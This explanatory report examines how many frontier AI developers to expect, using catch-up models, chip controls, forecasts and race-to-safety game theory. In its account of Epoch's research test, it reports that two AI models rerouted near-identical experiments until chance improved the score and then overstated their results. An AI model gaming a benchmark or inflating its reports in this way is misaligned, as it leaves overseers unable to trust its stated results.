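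Yearly change in deployment gap = λ₂ × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap is how much more widely its economy uses AI. When λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, imitation shrinks both gaps. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much better technology increases its use. The gaps still grow if β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂. Suppose imitation removes a fifth of each gap a year, so λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. The leader's advantage then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but grows if both are 0.3, since their product is 0.09.

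When λ₁ is positive, better AI speeds up AI research directly, and the technology gap grows by itself. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, varying all these numbers. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 39 to 62 per cent of them, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. λ₁ was positive in 96 per cent of these cases. In the remaining runs, the gap kept growing, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years.

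These percentages are weak evidence of how likely a permanent lead is. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and this assumption made AI progress feed on itself in about five out of eight runs. The calculation behind the upper limit also assumes that only the leader automates its research, and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. If followers automated their research too, λ₁ would be much lower. The model also compares whole economies in which AI can do any human job, whereas a company with a large lead could still lose its staff or investors.

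The simulations are more useful on timing. Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The toughest response, which restricted the leader's access to hardware and slowed its research, prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing research but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. If the same response came early, it prevented the gap in about 25 per cent of cases with self-reinforcing research.

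AI is still poor at doing research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

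Epoch's result is consistent with METR's findings because Epoch tested models working without people, while Anthropic's researchers choose the questions and check the answers themselves. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments very quickly can save a team a lot of time even if it rarely produces a good idea. Epoch's test also covered only one human discovery, and METR had data on stronger, unreleased models. But for AI research to speed itself up as it does in Sytsma's extreme cases, models would probably have to get much better at the work they failed at in Epoch's test.

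AI assistance could widen the gap between leaders and followers without reducing the number of leaders. If all three leading companies are speeding up by about the same amount, they will stay close to one another while the followers fall further behind. If one is speeding up much more than the others, the number of frontier developers could fall to one within a year or two. METR has not published a similar study of OpenAI or Google, so its research doesn't show which is happening.

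### How can governments change the cost of catching up?

A government policy that reduces the number of leaders may increase the number of followers, or the reverse.

| Policy | Likely effect on leaders | Likely effect on followers |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Fewer, because Chinese developers find it harder to lead | Fewer, or further behind |
| Measures against distillation | The same or more | Fewer |
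| Chinese countermeasures | Fewer, if they cause serious shortages | Fewer outside China |
| State funding of national developers | Little change | More |
| Approval before release | The same or fewer | Fewer, if each has to pay for its own tests |

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-design tools to China in 2022. In early 2025 it sorted all countries into three tiers (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Close allies faced no limit, most other countries could import 50,000 advanced chips a year unless the buyers met strict security rules, and China and other adversaries could import almost none. The Trump administration dropped the tiers in May 2025 but kept restrictions on China, and has changed the details since.

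Chip controls can work because a few companies supply things that nobody else can make. Akimitsu gives the most advanced chip-printing machines a concentration index of 10,000, meaning a single company supplies them all. Advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, scores 8,100, while cloud computing scores only 1,410. Stopping a company from making advanced chips is therefore easier than stopping it from renting them in another country.

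Better algorithms halve the cost of training in eight months, so if export controls doubled the price of computing for a follower that learned nothing from leaders, it would fall eight months further behind. The real effect is probably smaller because followers do learn from leaders. In 2026, after four years of controls, Chinese models were only four to eight months behind. But no Chinese developer has taken first place, and Moonshot had too few chips to serve its customers. The evidence fits the view that controls reduce the number of leaders more than the number of followers, although China might have had no leader by now even without them.

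Measures against distillation mainly make copying more expensive or slower. In the simple market model, either change allows a third leader and removes most followers. The leaders gain because they keep more of their sales.

Distillation is hard to stop in practice. Martindale (2026) suggests in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that developers may be able to block direct attacks, but that it is much harder to stop followers from buying other people's conversations with a model.

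China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to restrict its AI models, Martindale reports. Its strongest options involve minerals. Gallium, which some kinds of chip need, scores close to 9,800 on Akimitsu's concentration index because China produces nearly all of it, and China has required export licences for it since 2023. Such minerals make up a tiny part of a chip's cost, so a higher price would hardly matter to an AI developer, but a complete loss of supply could stop production. That would hurt the leading American developers as well as any follower that relies on the same factories. Developers with long contracts and large stocks of chips would cope best, so a prolonged shortage would hurt newcomers more.

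That threat should weaken over time if other countries respond. Akimitsu finds that mineral supplies are concentrated mainly because refining is concentrated, and countries can build refineries. Gallium, for example, occurs in small amounts in ordinary aluminium ore.

State funding can create followers fairly cheaply. South Korea's government chose five teams in 2025 to develop national models, offered them computing power and data, and planned to narrow the field to two. Such a team can learn from open-weight models and published methods, so it can get a useful model for a small fraction of what a leader spends. Becoming a leader is much harder, because a government would have to pay billions of dollars a year for several generations of models while private rivals kept raising their own spending.

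### Would approval rules protect the leaders?

Approval rules add a fixed cost that weighs more heavily on developers with small budgets. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI in the US Congress: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would make the Trump administration's current practice official. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

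Suppose regulatory approval costs $50 million for each model, a leader spends $400 million on a model and a follower spends $70 million on its copy. Approval raises the leader's cost by 12.5 per cent and the follower's by 71 per cent. The copy then costs 27 per cent as much as the original instead of 18 per cent. A regulator could reduce the cost of approval by accepting simpler tests for models no more capable than those it had already approved, much as Congress did for generic drugs in 1984. That would be harder to justify for AI than for drugs, because two models with the same test scores can behave quite differently.

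The threshold for regulation also matters. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. GPT-4 used about twice that amount, so a rule based only on computation would have covered it. The same rule would have missed DeepSeek's V3, which used about a third of the threshold amount but scores higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. Officials can also classify a model by its abilities, but Caputo expects the computation threshold to matter more in practice because it is easier to apply.

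Approval also takes time, which could hurt leaders more than followers. A two-month review cuts a six-month lead to four months if the follower is approaching the same ability through its own research and its model doesn't need a review. The United States could require a review of any model sold to Americans, but it has no direct power to stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights elsewhere. If a follower can start copying only when the leader's model goes on sale, the review delays the leader and the copy equally.

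### What could bring followers closer?

Followers would catch up more easily if spending more stopped making models much more capable. In early 2025, Caputo described one way this might happen. Developers had improved their models for years by using more text and computation in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. But reports suggested that the latest large runs had been disappointing. One estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already being trained on about 15 trillion.

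The "pretraining frontier" is Caputo's term for the most that developers can achieve by enlarging pretraining alone. If the leaders are stuck there, followers can reach the same level a little later and will then have caught up. He therefore thought the end of progress from pretraining would probably bring "many more companies producing frontier models".

John Sutton's theory of sunk costs supports the same conclusion, since it predicts that more firms can lead when quality is more expensive to improve. But the number rises slowly. In the simple version of the theory, there is room for six leaders if doubling a model's value multiplies its cost by a thousand, and for ten if it multiplies the cost by about 75,000.

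The frontier became crowded around the time Caputo was writing, when DeepSeek released R1, but the gap between American and Chinese models had widened again by November 2025. Developers had found that they could improve models through reinforcement learning and by letting them reason for longer, and the leaders could afford to do much more of both. A clever follower can catch up quickly while a new method is still cheap, but the biggest spenders regain the advantage once they scale the method up. The frontier would therefore stay crowded only if every important method ran into diminishing returns, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year.

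Followers can also use AI for their own research. Open-weight models give them tools about as good as the leader's were some months earlier. If those tools speed up followers' work as much as similar tools sped up the leader's, followers will accelerate in the same way after the same delay, and the lag in months will stay about the same. The lag could shrink if a follower's researchers made better use of their tools, or grow if the leader had far more computing power for experiments.

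Leaked ideas help as well, but models can't yet reliably put them into practice. In a second part of Epoch's test, Owen and Bye tried newer models that had probably been trained on the human researchers' paper. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the published method but stopped after several experiments went badly. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short of the original result. If these models are typical, a follower that learns a leader's methods will still need experienced researchers to make them work.

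## How many frontier developers should we expect?

On 26 November 2026, Parekh called AI a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google. Parekh compared model scores, revenue and valuations, while Pejic asked which companies could raise enough money to keep going. A useful forecast therefore needs a counting rule that people can apply later without arguing about what it meant.

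### Questions with definite answers

How many separately owned organisations will have a model within three, six and twelve months of the best one at the end of 2027, and how many at the end of 2030?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index suits these questions because it uses one scale across several years. To get the six-month count for 31 December 2027, one would look up the highest score of any model released by 30 June, then count the organisations whose best model in December scores at least as high. Three more rules remove most of the room for argument:

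- Companies with the same controlling owner count once. xAI belongs to SpaceX, so the merger of SpaceX and Tesla that Parekh reported in November doesn't change the count. Google owns only a minority of Anthropic, so those two count separately.
- An organisation must have trained its model from the beginning. If adapting someone else's open-weight model were enough, one good release could add dozens of names.
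- Only models that outside testers can reach count, so the answers will miss anything the leaders keep to themselves.

For late 2026, a rough count puts three developers within three months of the frontier and about six within six months. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi bring the twelve-month count to about eleven. The three-month count is the least reliable, because the frontier rises only about 3.5 points in three months, less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

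### How did earlier predictions turn out?

In 2023, monopoly looked like a real possibility. In *Who will provide AI to the world?*, Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues described three ways the market could become concentrated. Larger training runs might remain worthwhile for the companies that could afford them, users' data might keep improving the most popular models, and other companies' software might become tied to those models. They thought it was too early to say whether any of this would happen.

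The market has since become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the concentration index for model services at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13 per cent within 18 months. The paper calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", but the index is still above the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. Research summarised by Harvard's D3 suggests that one reason no monopoly formed is that AI models depend much less than Facebook did on becoming more valuable to each user as others join.

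The opposite prediction was only half right. A leaked Google memo from April 2023, "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", argued that open models would outcompete both companies. Prices did collapse. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) notes that a million tokens at GPT-3's level of ability cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. But open models are still some months behind, and Google and OpenAI remain at the frontier. Nicolas argues that the leading companies don't need to protect any particular model as long as they stay ahead with the next one.

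The French developer Mistral made a more accurate prediction in a 2023 memo, writing that "an oligopoly is shaping up", according to tmychow in *The Intelligence Consolidation*. An oligopoly did form, although Mistral is not one of its leading members.

Predictions that named particular companies did worse. A prediction-market page, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, listed four frontier labs in April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It also named Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face as organisations that would join them by using about ten times as much computation, but only Meta has come close. The page didn't mention xAI, Moonshot or DeepSeek, which were all founded in 2023.

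More recent assessments have gone out of date within months. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis declared a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic and put Google fifth, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026). It said Google had left its own research short of AI chips by leasing up to a million of them to Anthropic with no right to take them back. By the end of October Google was first on the Artificial Analysis index. Also in July, Gryc (2026), in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, warned that two new Chinese models close to the frontier were a major threat to Anthropic. Gryc could still be right in the long run, but Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly, so the models' release did not have the quick effect that the title suggests.

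A forecast can also come true under one definition of a frontier developer but not under another. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 83 per cent chance of "yes" to the question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), and the site resolved it as "yes" in May 2024. Chinese models were only just reaching the level of GPT-4 that month, so China had no frontier developer under a definition that requires nearly matching the best model.

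### What do current forecasts say?

Few published forecasts give a number of developers. *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) put that question to Metaculus users, and by late 2025 the estimate from 67 forecasters was six. A group of 33 forecasters predicted how many new companies would become leading labs before 2030 and within two years of being founded. They gave a 45 per cent chance to two or three, 41 per cent to none or one, and 11 per cent to four or five.

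Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects "three, maybe four" large players. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared AI to cloud computing, where entry takes a lot of skill as well as money. He argued that a newcomer investing $100 billion would be betting that it could match the established firms' skills, and that its entry would lower everyone's profit margins. Amodei has an obvious interest in investors believing this, but the comparison is reasonable. Three companies hold 63 per cent of the cloud market, according to Akimitsu, and many smaller ones share the rest.

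*Dream machine* (2026) predicts that the dominance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will have weakened by 2031, but it expects the AI market to look like the cloud market of 2024, which also had three large firms. It differs from Amodei mainly on which companies will be at the top, and it says there is a real chance that the leading one will be a company few people have heard of yet.

According to tmychow, the number of frontier developers depends on whether larger training runs keep producing better models. If models stop improving, open models will make the labs' products interchangeable. If progress slows and depends on separate research ideas, each lab may lead in its own niche. If larger runs keep improving models, their cost will drive out all but a few developers, which is the outcome tmychow would bet on.

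*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) separates how interchangeable models become from how much they cost to build, which tmychow treats together. Interchangeable models would resemble generic drugs if they were cheap, or crude oil, which only very large companies can afford to drill for, if they were expensive. If models stay expensive and distinct, the big technology companies win. If they become cheap but distinct, there will be many specialised frontiers, and a single count of frontier developers will mean much less. Gahntz doesn't say how likely each case is.

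Matsuoka gives probabilities for five scenarios between 2026 and 2030. The scenarios describe the whole industry, not the number of developers, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Scenario | Probability | What happens | Likely effect on the number of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlord oligopoly | 25% | Owners of older, paid-off chips set low prices, and closed developers rent from them | Little change |
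| Commoditisation crash | 25% | Demand grows too slowly to pay for new data centres, or prices for the best models collapse | Fewer |
| Jevons absorption | 20% | Demand grows at least 2.5-fold a year and fills the new data centres | The same or more |
| System-layer re-differentiation | 18% | Models become interchangeable, and profits come from the software, data and trust around them | Little change |
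| Geopolitical bifurcation | 12% | Governments restrict trade in models, and the world splits into blocs | At least one leader in each bloc, if each has enough chips |

Matsuoka's probabilities are judgements, and they changed a lot during the writing. The probability of a crash started at 15 per cent, rose to 30 and ended at 25. Evidence since July makes an early crash look less likely. Pejic reports that revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI is growing by roughly 50 per cent a quarter.

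Other forecasts count models instead of developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 45 and 148 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI expects more than 200 by 2030. That threshold is only about five times the computation used to train GPT-4, so most of these models will probably be well behind the frontier by then. They also needn't come from many companies, since ten developers that each released four such models a year would produce 200 in five years.

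### Who has entered and left since 2022?

New developers have often become followers, but they have rarely become leaders.

| What happened | Examples |
|---|---|
| Came within about six months of the lead | Meta, xAI (founded 2023), Moonshot (founded 2023) |
| Lost its founders and many staff to a larger company | Inflection to Microsoft, Adept to Amazon, Character.AI to Google (all 2024) |
| Merged with another developer or a larger company | Google Brain with DeepMind (2023), xAI with SpaceX (2026), Cohere with Aleph Alpha (agreed 2026) |
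| Started recently | Reflection (2024), Thinking Machines (2025), Discovery Loop (2026) |

Companies have mostly left the frontier by losing their people, not by going bankrupt. Mergers have mainly involved followers. Most recently, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha agreed to merge (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The prediction-market page that listed the four labs of 2023 also showed a 47 per cent chance that two top AI labs would merge by the end of 2027. That seems high for the three leaders, because competition authorities would probably object, but it is plausible for the companies just behind them.

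Investors are still funding newcomers. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has just raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. That is a lot for a company with 43 staff, but less than the $1.5 billion Matsuoka estimates for one frontier training run.

The top of the industry has changed much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all on the April 2023 list and are the three leaders now. Microsoft was also on the list but now works largely with other companies' models. xAI took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025 and then fell back. That makes one entry and two exits in about 3.6 years.

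A simple calculation extends this record into the future:

Leaders next year = leaders this year × (1 − exit rate) + entries per year

The developers spent a total of about 13 company-years at the frontier, and two of them left, so the exit rate is about 15 per cent a year. One developer entered in 3.6 years, which is about 0.28 a year. Starting from three leaders, the formula gives 2.8 at the end of 2027 and 2.5 at the end of 2030. If Microsoft never belonged on the list, the exit rate falls to about 8 per cent and the estimate for the end of 2030 rises to 3.1. Three events are very little evidence, but both versions suggest that the number of leaders will stay near three unless something changes.

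### What could move the number away from three?

Cheaper copying should mainly add followers. Matsuoka estimates that building a model roughly as capable as the previous frontier costs about $40 million in 2026 and will cost about $5 million by 2030. These figures assume the developer starts from someone else's open-weight model, so such copies don't add to the total under the counting rules above.

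Training a competitive model from scratch will cost far more. A frontier run would cost roughly $10 billion to $17 billion in 2029, on Matsuoka's projections. If better algorithms keep halving the cost every eight months, matching that model a year later would cost about $3 billion to $6 billion. Learning from the leaders might cut this to around $1 billion. A dozen companies and governments could perhaps afford that, but probably not a hundred.

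The cost of leading rises with the money that customers and investors supply. In early 2025 tmychow estimated that keeping up the pace would require a $19 billion training run in 2028, in a data centre costing $152 billion to $304 billion. Even the lower figure would have taken all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow. Investors have since supplied more money than that comparison suggested they would. Anthropic has raised $107 billion by selling shares to the public and through a private placement.

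Pejic thinks the same share sale has made it harder for OpenAI to remain a frontier developer. The sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion rather than the expected $2 trillion, which makes investors more cautious about a rival with weaker finances. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter against Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating loss was 24 times as large. The loss ratio exaggerates the difference, since a ratio of two losses can be huge just because the smaller one is close to zero. OpenAI's revenue would also reach about $50 billion a quarter within a year if it kept growing by half each quarter. Still, OpenAI depends more on investors' patience than the other two leaders do, so it is the most likely of the three to drop out for lack of money.

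State support could add another leading developer, most likely a Chinese one. Akimitsu's concentration index by country has nearly doubled since 2023, so new competitors at the frontier are likely to come from the United States or China. A Chinese leader would need many more advanced chips than Chinese developers can get now, so one is more likely to emerge by 2030 than by 2027.

AI-accelerated research could lower the number of frontier developers by putting one company far ahead of the others, or raise it by spreading the skill of building models to many companies.

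The following ranges are this reference's own judgement, and they should contain the true number about four times out of five.

| Distance from the best released model | Late 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 months | 3 | 3 (range 2–5) | 3 (range 1–7) |
| Within 6 months | About 6 | 5 (range 3–9) | 5 (range 2–12) |
| Within 12 months | About 11 | 12 (range 7–18) | 10 (range 4–25) |

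The six-month estimate falls slightly because the leaders seem to be speeding up and some followers won't keep pace. The twelve-month estimate is lower for 2030 than for 2027 because training a model from scratch will be expensive even if it only matches the frontier of a year earlier.

### Four outcomes and their signs

The four outcomes below refer to the number of developers within three months of the best model. The probabilities are again this reference's own judgement.

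| Frontier developers | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | Most similar industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 20% | The most advanced chip-printing machines, which only ASML makes |
| Two to four | 75% | 55% | Advanced logic chips, or cloud computing |
| Five to ten | 15% | 20% | Crude oil, or logic chips around 2010 |
| More than ten | Under 1% | 5% | Generic pills |

**A single leader** would most likely emerge if one company's AI sped up its research much more than rivals' AI sped up theirs, and the company kept its methods secret. The clearest sign would be one developer staying more than six months ahead of the second-placed one for two or three quarters. Assessments like METR's could give an earlier warning if they covered all three leaders and showed that only one was accelerating. A financial crash could also leave a single leader. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026)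 compares AI to the railways and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust unless regulators act first.

**Two to four** frontier developers will remain if present conditions continue, with larger training runs still paying off and enough customers still paying much more for the best models. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic took about 42 per cent of the revenue on OpenRouter in May 2026 while supplying only about 11 per cent of the tokens. As long as that gap stays wide and the same few companies take turns in first place, a small group of leaders can cover its costs. A fall from three to two would probably show up in a company's finances before its test scores, for example if it skipped a generation of models or had to sell shares at a much lower valuation.

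There would be **five to ten** frontier developers if followers caught up. They would catch up if spending more on training stopped producing clearly better models, or if Chinese developers got all the chips they wanted. Meta, xAI or Moonshot would then take first place on a broad index and stay near the top for a year, and the price of the best models would fall towards what followers charge.

But a crowded frontier might not last. Matsuoka treats a price cut of more than 30 per cent on leading models as a warning of a crash, in which a major developer would have to restructure or merge. If more companies caught up, prices could fall and force out the companies with the largest debts and computing contracts. The number of leaders would then rise for a year or two before dropping, possibly below three.

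**More than ten.** For the count to pass ten, building a leading model would have to become routine. Amodei raises this possibility as the main objection to his forecast of three or four. If AI models can build other AI models, he says, the ability could spread throughout the economy. Patel adds that ideas in AI research already spread unusually fast. One sign of this shift would be a company less than two years old reaching the frontier on a small budget. Another would be AI models reliably inventing good training methods by themselves, which they failed to do in Epoch's test this year. If a leader published the weights of its best model, others could run a frontier model at once, but the counting rules would treat them as users, not developers.

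The assumption that matters most is whether a leader can keep the benefits of AI-accelerated research to itself. The 20 per cent chance of a single leader in 2030 comes from a rough calculation. It assumes a 20 per cent chance that one company's research feeds on itself in a way that rivals can't copy. In that case the chance of a single leader is 60 per cent, and otherwise it is 10 per cent:

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

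The chance of a single leader would be 30 per cent if such a runaway lead had a 40 per cent chance of happening, and 10 per cent if it had none. The next most important assumption is how long investors will keep funding leaders that lose money. If they stopped in 2027, there would most likely be two leaders, almost certainly including Google, because its other businesses could pay for its research.

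## Is safety easier to coordinate among fewer developers?

In theory, two to four frontier developers should find it easier to agree on safety than ten would. In most models of AI races, danger grows with the number of developers, and breaking an agreement is more tempting when each member gets only a small share of its benefits. But the same models suggest that how close the race is, how badly each developer wants to win, and how soon the others would notice cheating matter at least as much. Having very few developers also creates dangers that race models leave out.

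### Why racing developers take fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

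A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and that all teams start with the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

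s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. Here n is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters relative to risk-taking in deciding the winner, and e is how strongly each team objects to a rival winning. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 90 per cent for ten. Risk rises because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals, while cutting corners improves its chances by the same amount however many rivals it has.

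The risk is lower when skill matters more than corner-cutting, which in the model means a higher μ. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks when μ is 4 and e is 1:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| 6 | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

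In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams have more information. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. When every team's capability is public, the winner's level of safety is the gap between the best two teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The number of teams then matters only because the best two tend to be closer together in a larger field. With μ at 4, the average gap is 1.33 for two teams and 0.36 for ten.

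In one case a larger field is safer. When each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2.1 per cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

In this model, developers race once, one of them wins, and only the winner's AI can do harm. In the real industry, several frontier models are in use at the same time. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3 per cent with three models and about 9.6 per cent with ten, even if no developer neglected safety. Real developers also compete again with each new generation of models, so they can respond to a rival that breaks an agreement.

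### When does it pay to keep an agreement?

Suppose n developers agree to hold back from something profitable but dangerous. While they all hold back, they share a prize worth 1 each period, so each gets 1/n. A developer that breaks the agreement takes the whole prize once. The others then stop holding back too, and nobody earns anything afterwards.

Let δ be the discount factor, meaning what a dollar in the next period is worth today. A developer that keeps the agreement gets:

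1/n + δ/n + δ²/n + … = (1/n) / (1 − δ)

A developer that breaks it gets 1. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if (1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The discount factor therefore has to be at least 0.5 for two developers, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four, 0.83 for six and 0.9 for ten. Economists use the same condition to explain when price-fixing cartels last, so developers that can agree on safety may also be able to fix prices.

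Impatience alone would not rule out an agreement among many developers. If a period is six months and money six months away is worth 5 per cent less, δ is 0.95 and an agreement could hold among as many as twenty developers. But δ also has to account for the chance that there will be no next period. If each developer sees a one-in-four chance in any six months that a rival will pull permanently ahead and end the agreement, δ falls to 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, and the agreement can hold among at most three developers.

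The time it takes to detect cheating can matter as much as the number of developers. If cheating goes unnoticed for k periods, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three developers that take two periods to notice need a discount factor of at least 0.82, close to the 0.83 needed by six developers that notice after one.

Copying adds developers, which makes agreement harder, but it also reduces what a developer can gain by cheating, because rivals soon offer something similar. If a developer that cheats can take only half the prize, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 2/n. Six developers then need a discount factor of at least 0.67, the same as three developers when cheating wins the whole prize.

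### What newer models add

The repeated game above assumes that holding back is worth something. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when that is true for two firms that can each change speed at any time. In its model, safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is less than 1, and each firm can advance its AI at any speed up to 1. If the more advanced AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

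In the simplest version, the disaster rate λ is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, and the result depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. They would earn more by racing together than by slowing together.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint can last. Each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing breaks down, because a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival doesn't.

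When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The second is higher because a firm that slows down alone falls behind its rival as well as giving up growth. Between the two thresholds, the firms can keep to a safe pace if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up.

Danger alone can therefore restrain firms, but only if it is high enough and they believe in it. Another two-player model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), also finds that a shared risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily deter a race. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions biological weapons as a possible example of danger that did restrain people. These weapons are quite likely to infect whoever uses them, which may explain why they have been used so little even though the treaty against them is weak.

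Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that keep new models internal before releasing them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices, and in much of the middle range restraint fails once the delay passes a certain length. They therefore see value in outside evaluators, such as METR, that track developers' internal models.

That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In a single race, learning that a rival is close behind only gives a developer a reason to hurry. But if the race is a continuing one, knowing that others will see it speed up can deter a developer from doing so. An agreement mostly requires information about whether developers are following the rules, and an evaluator could often confirm that without telling each company exactly how good its rivals' models are.

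Both recent models that vary the number of firms support the view that more firms mean more risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed and less on safety. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model also implies that giving firms more resources can make them safer when there are only a few of them. In that case, taxing or rationing computing power could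 do harm.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on the effect. In that model, a lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. Labs deciding together would accept a month's delay if it reduced the danger by r, or 0.25 percentage points. If three labs decided separately, each would require a reduction of 8.3 points. Part of the difference comes from each lab counting only its own share of the danger, but most of it comes from the wish to get ahead.

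| Labs in the race | Share of computing spent on making models more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |
| 3, with a head start worth half as much | 8% | 49% |

The 75 per cent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the levels. Those differences also depend on how danger grows with the number of labs. The table assumes that adding labs creates no extra danger if every lab keeps the same pace. If each new lab adds a danger of its own, labs may slow down as others enter, though the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

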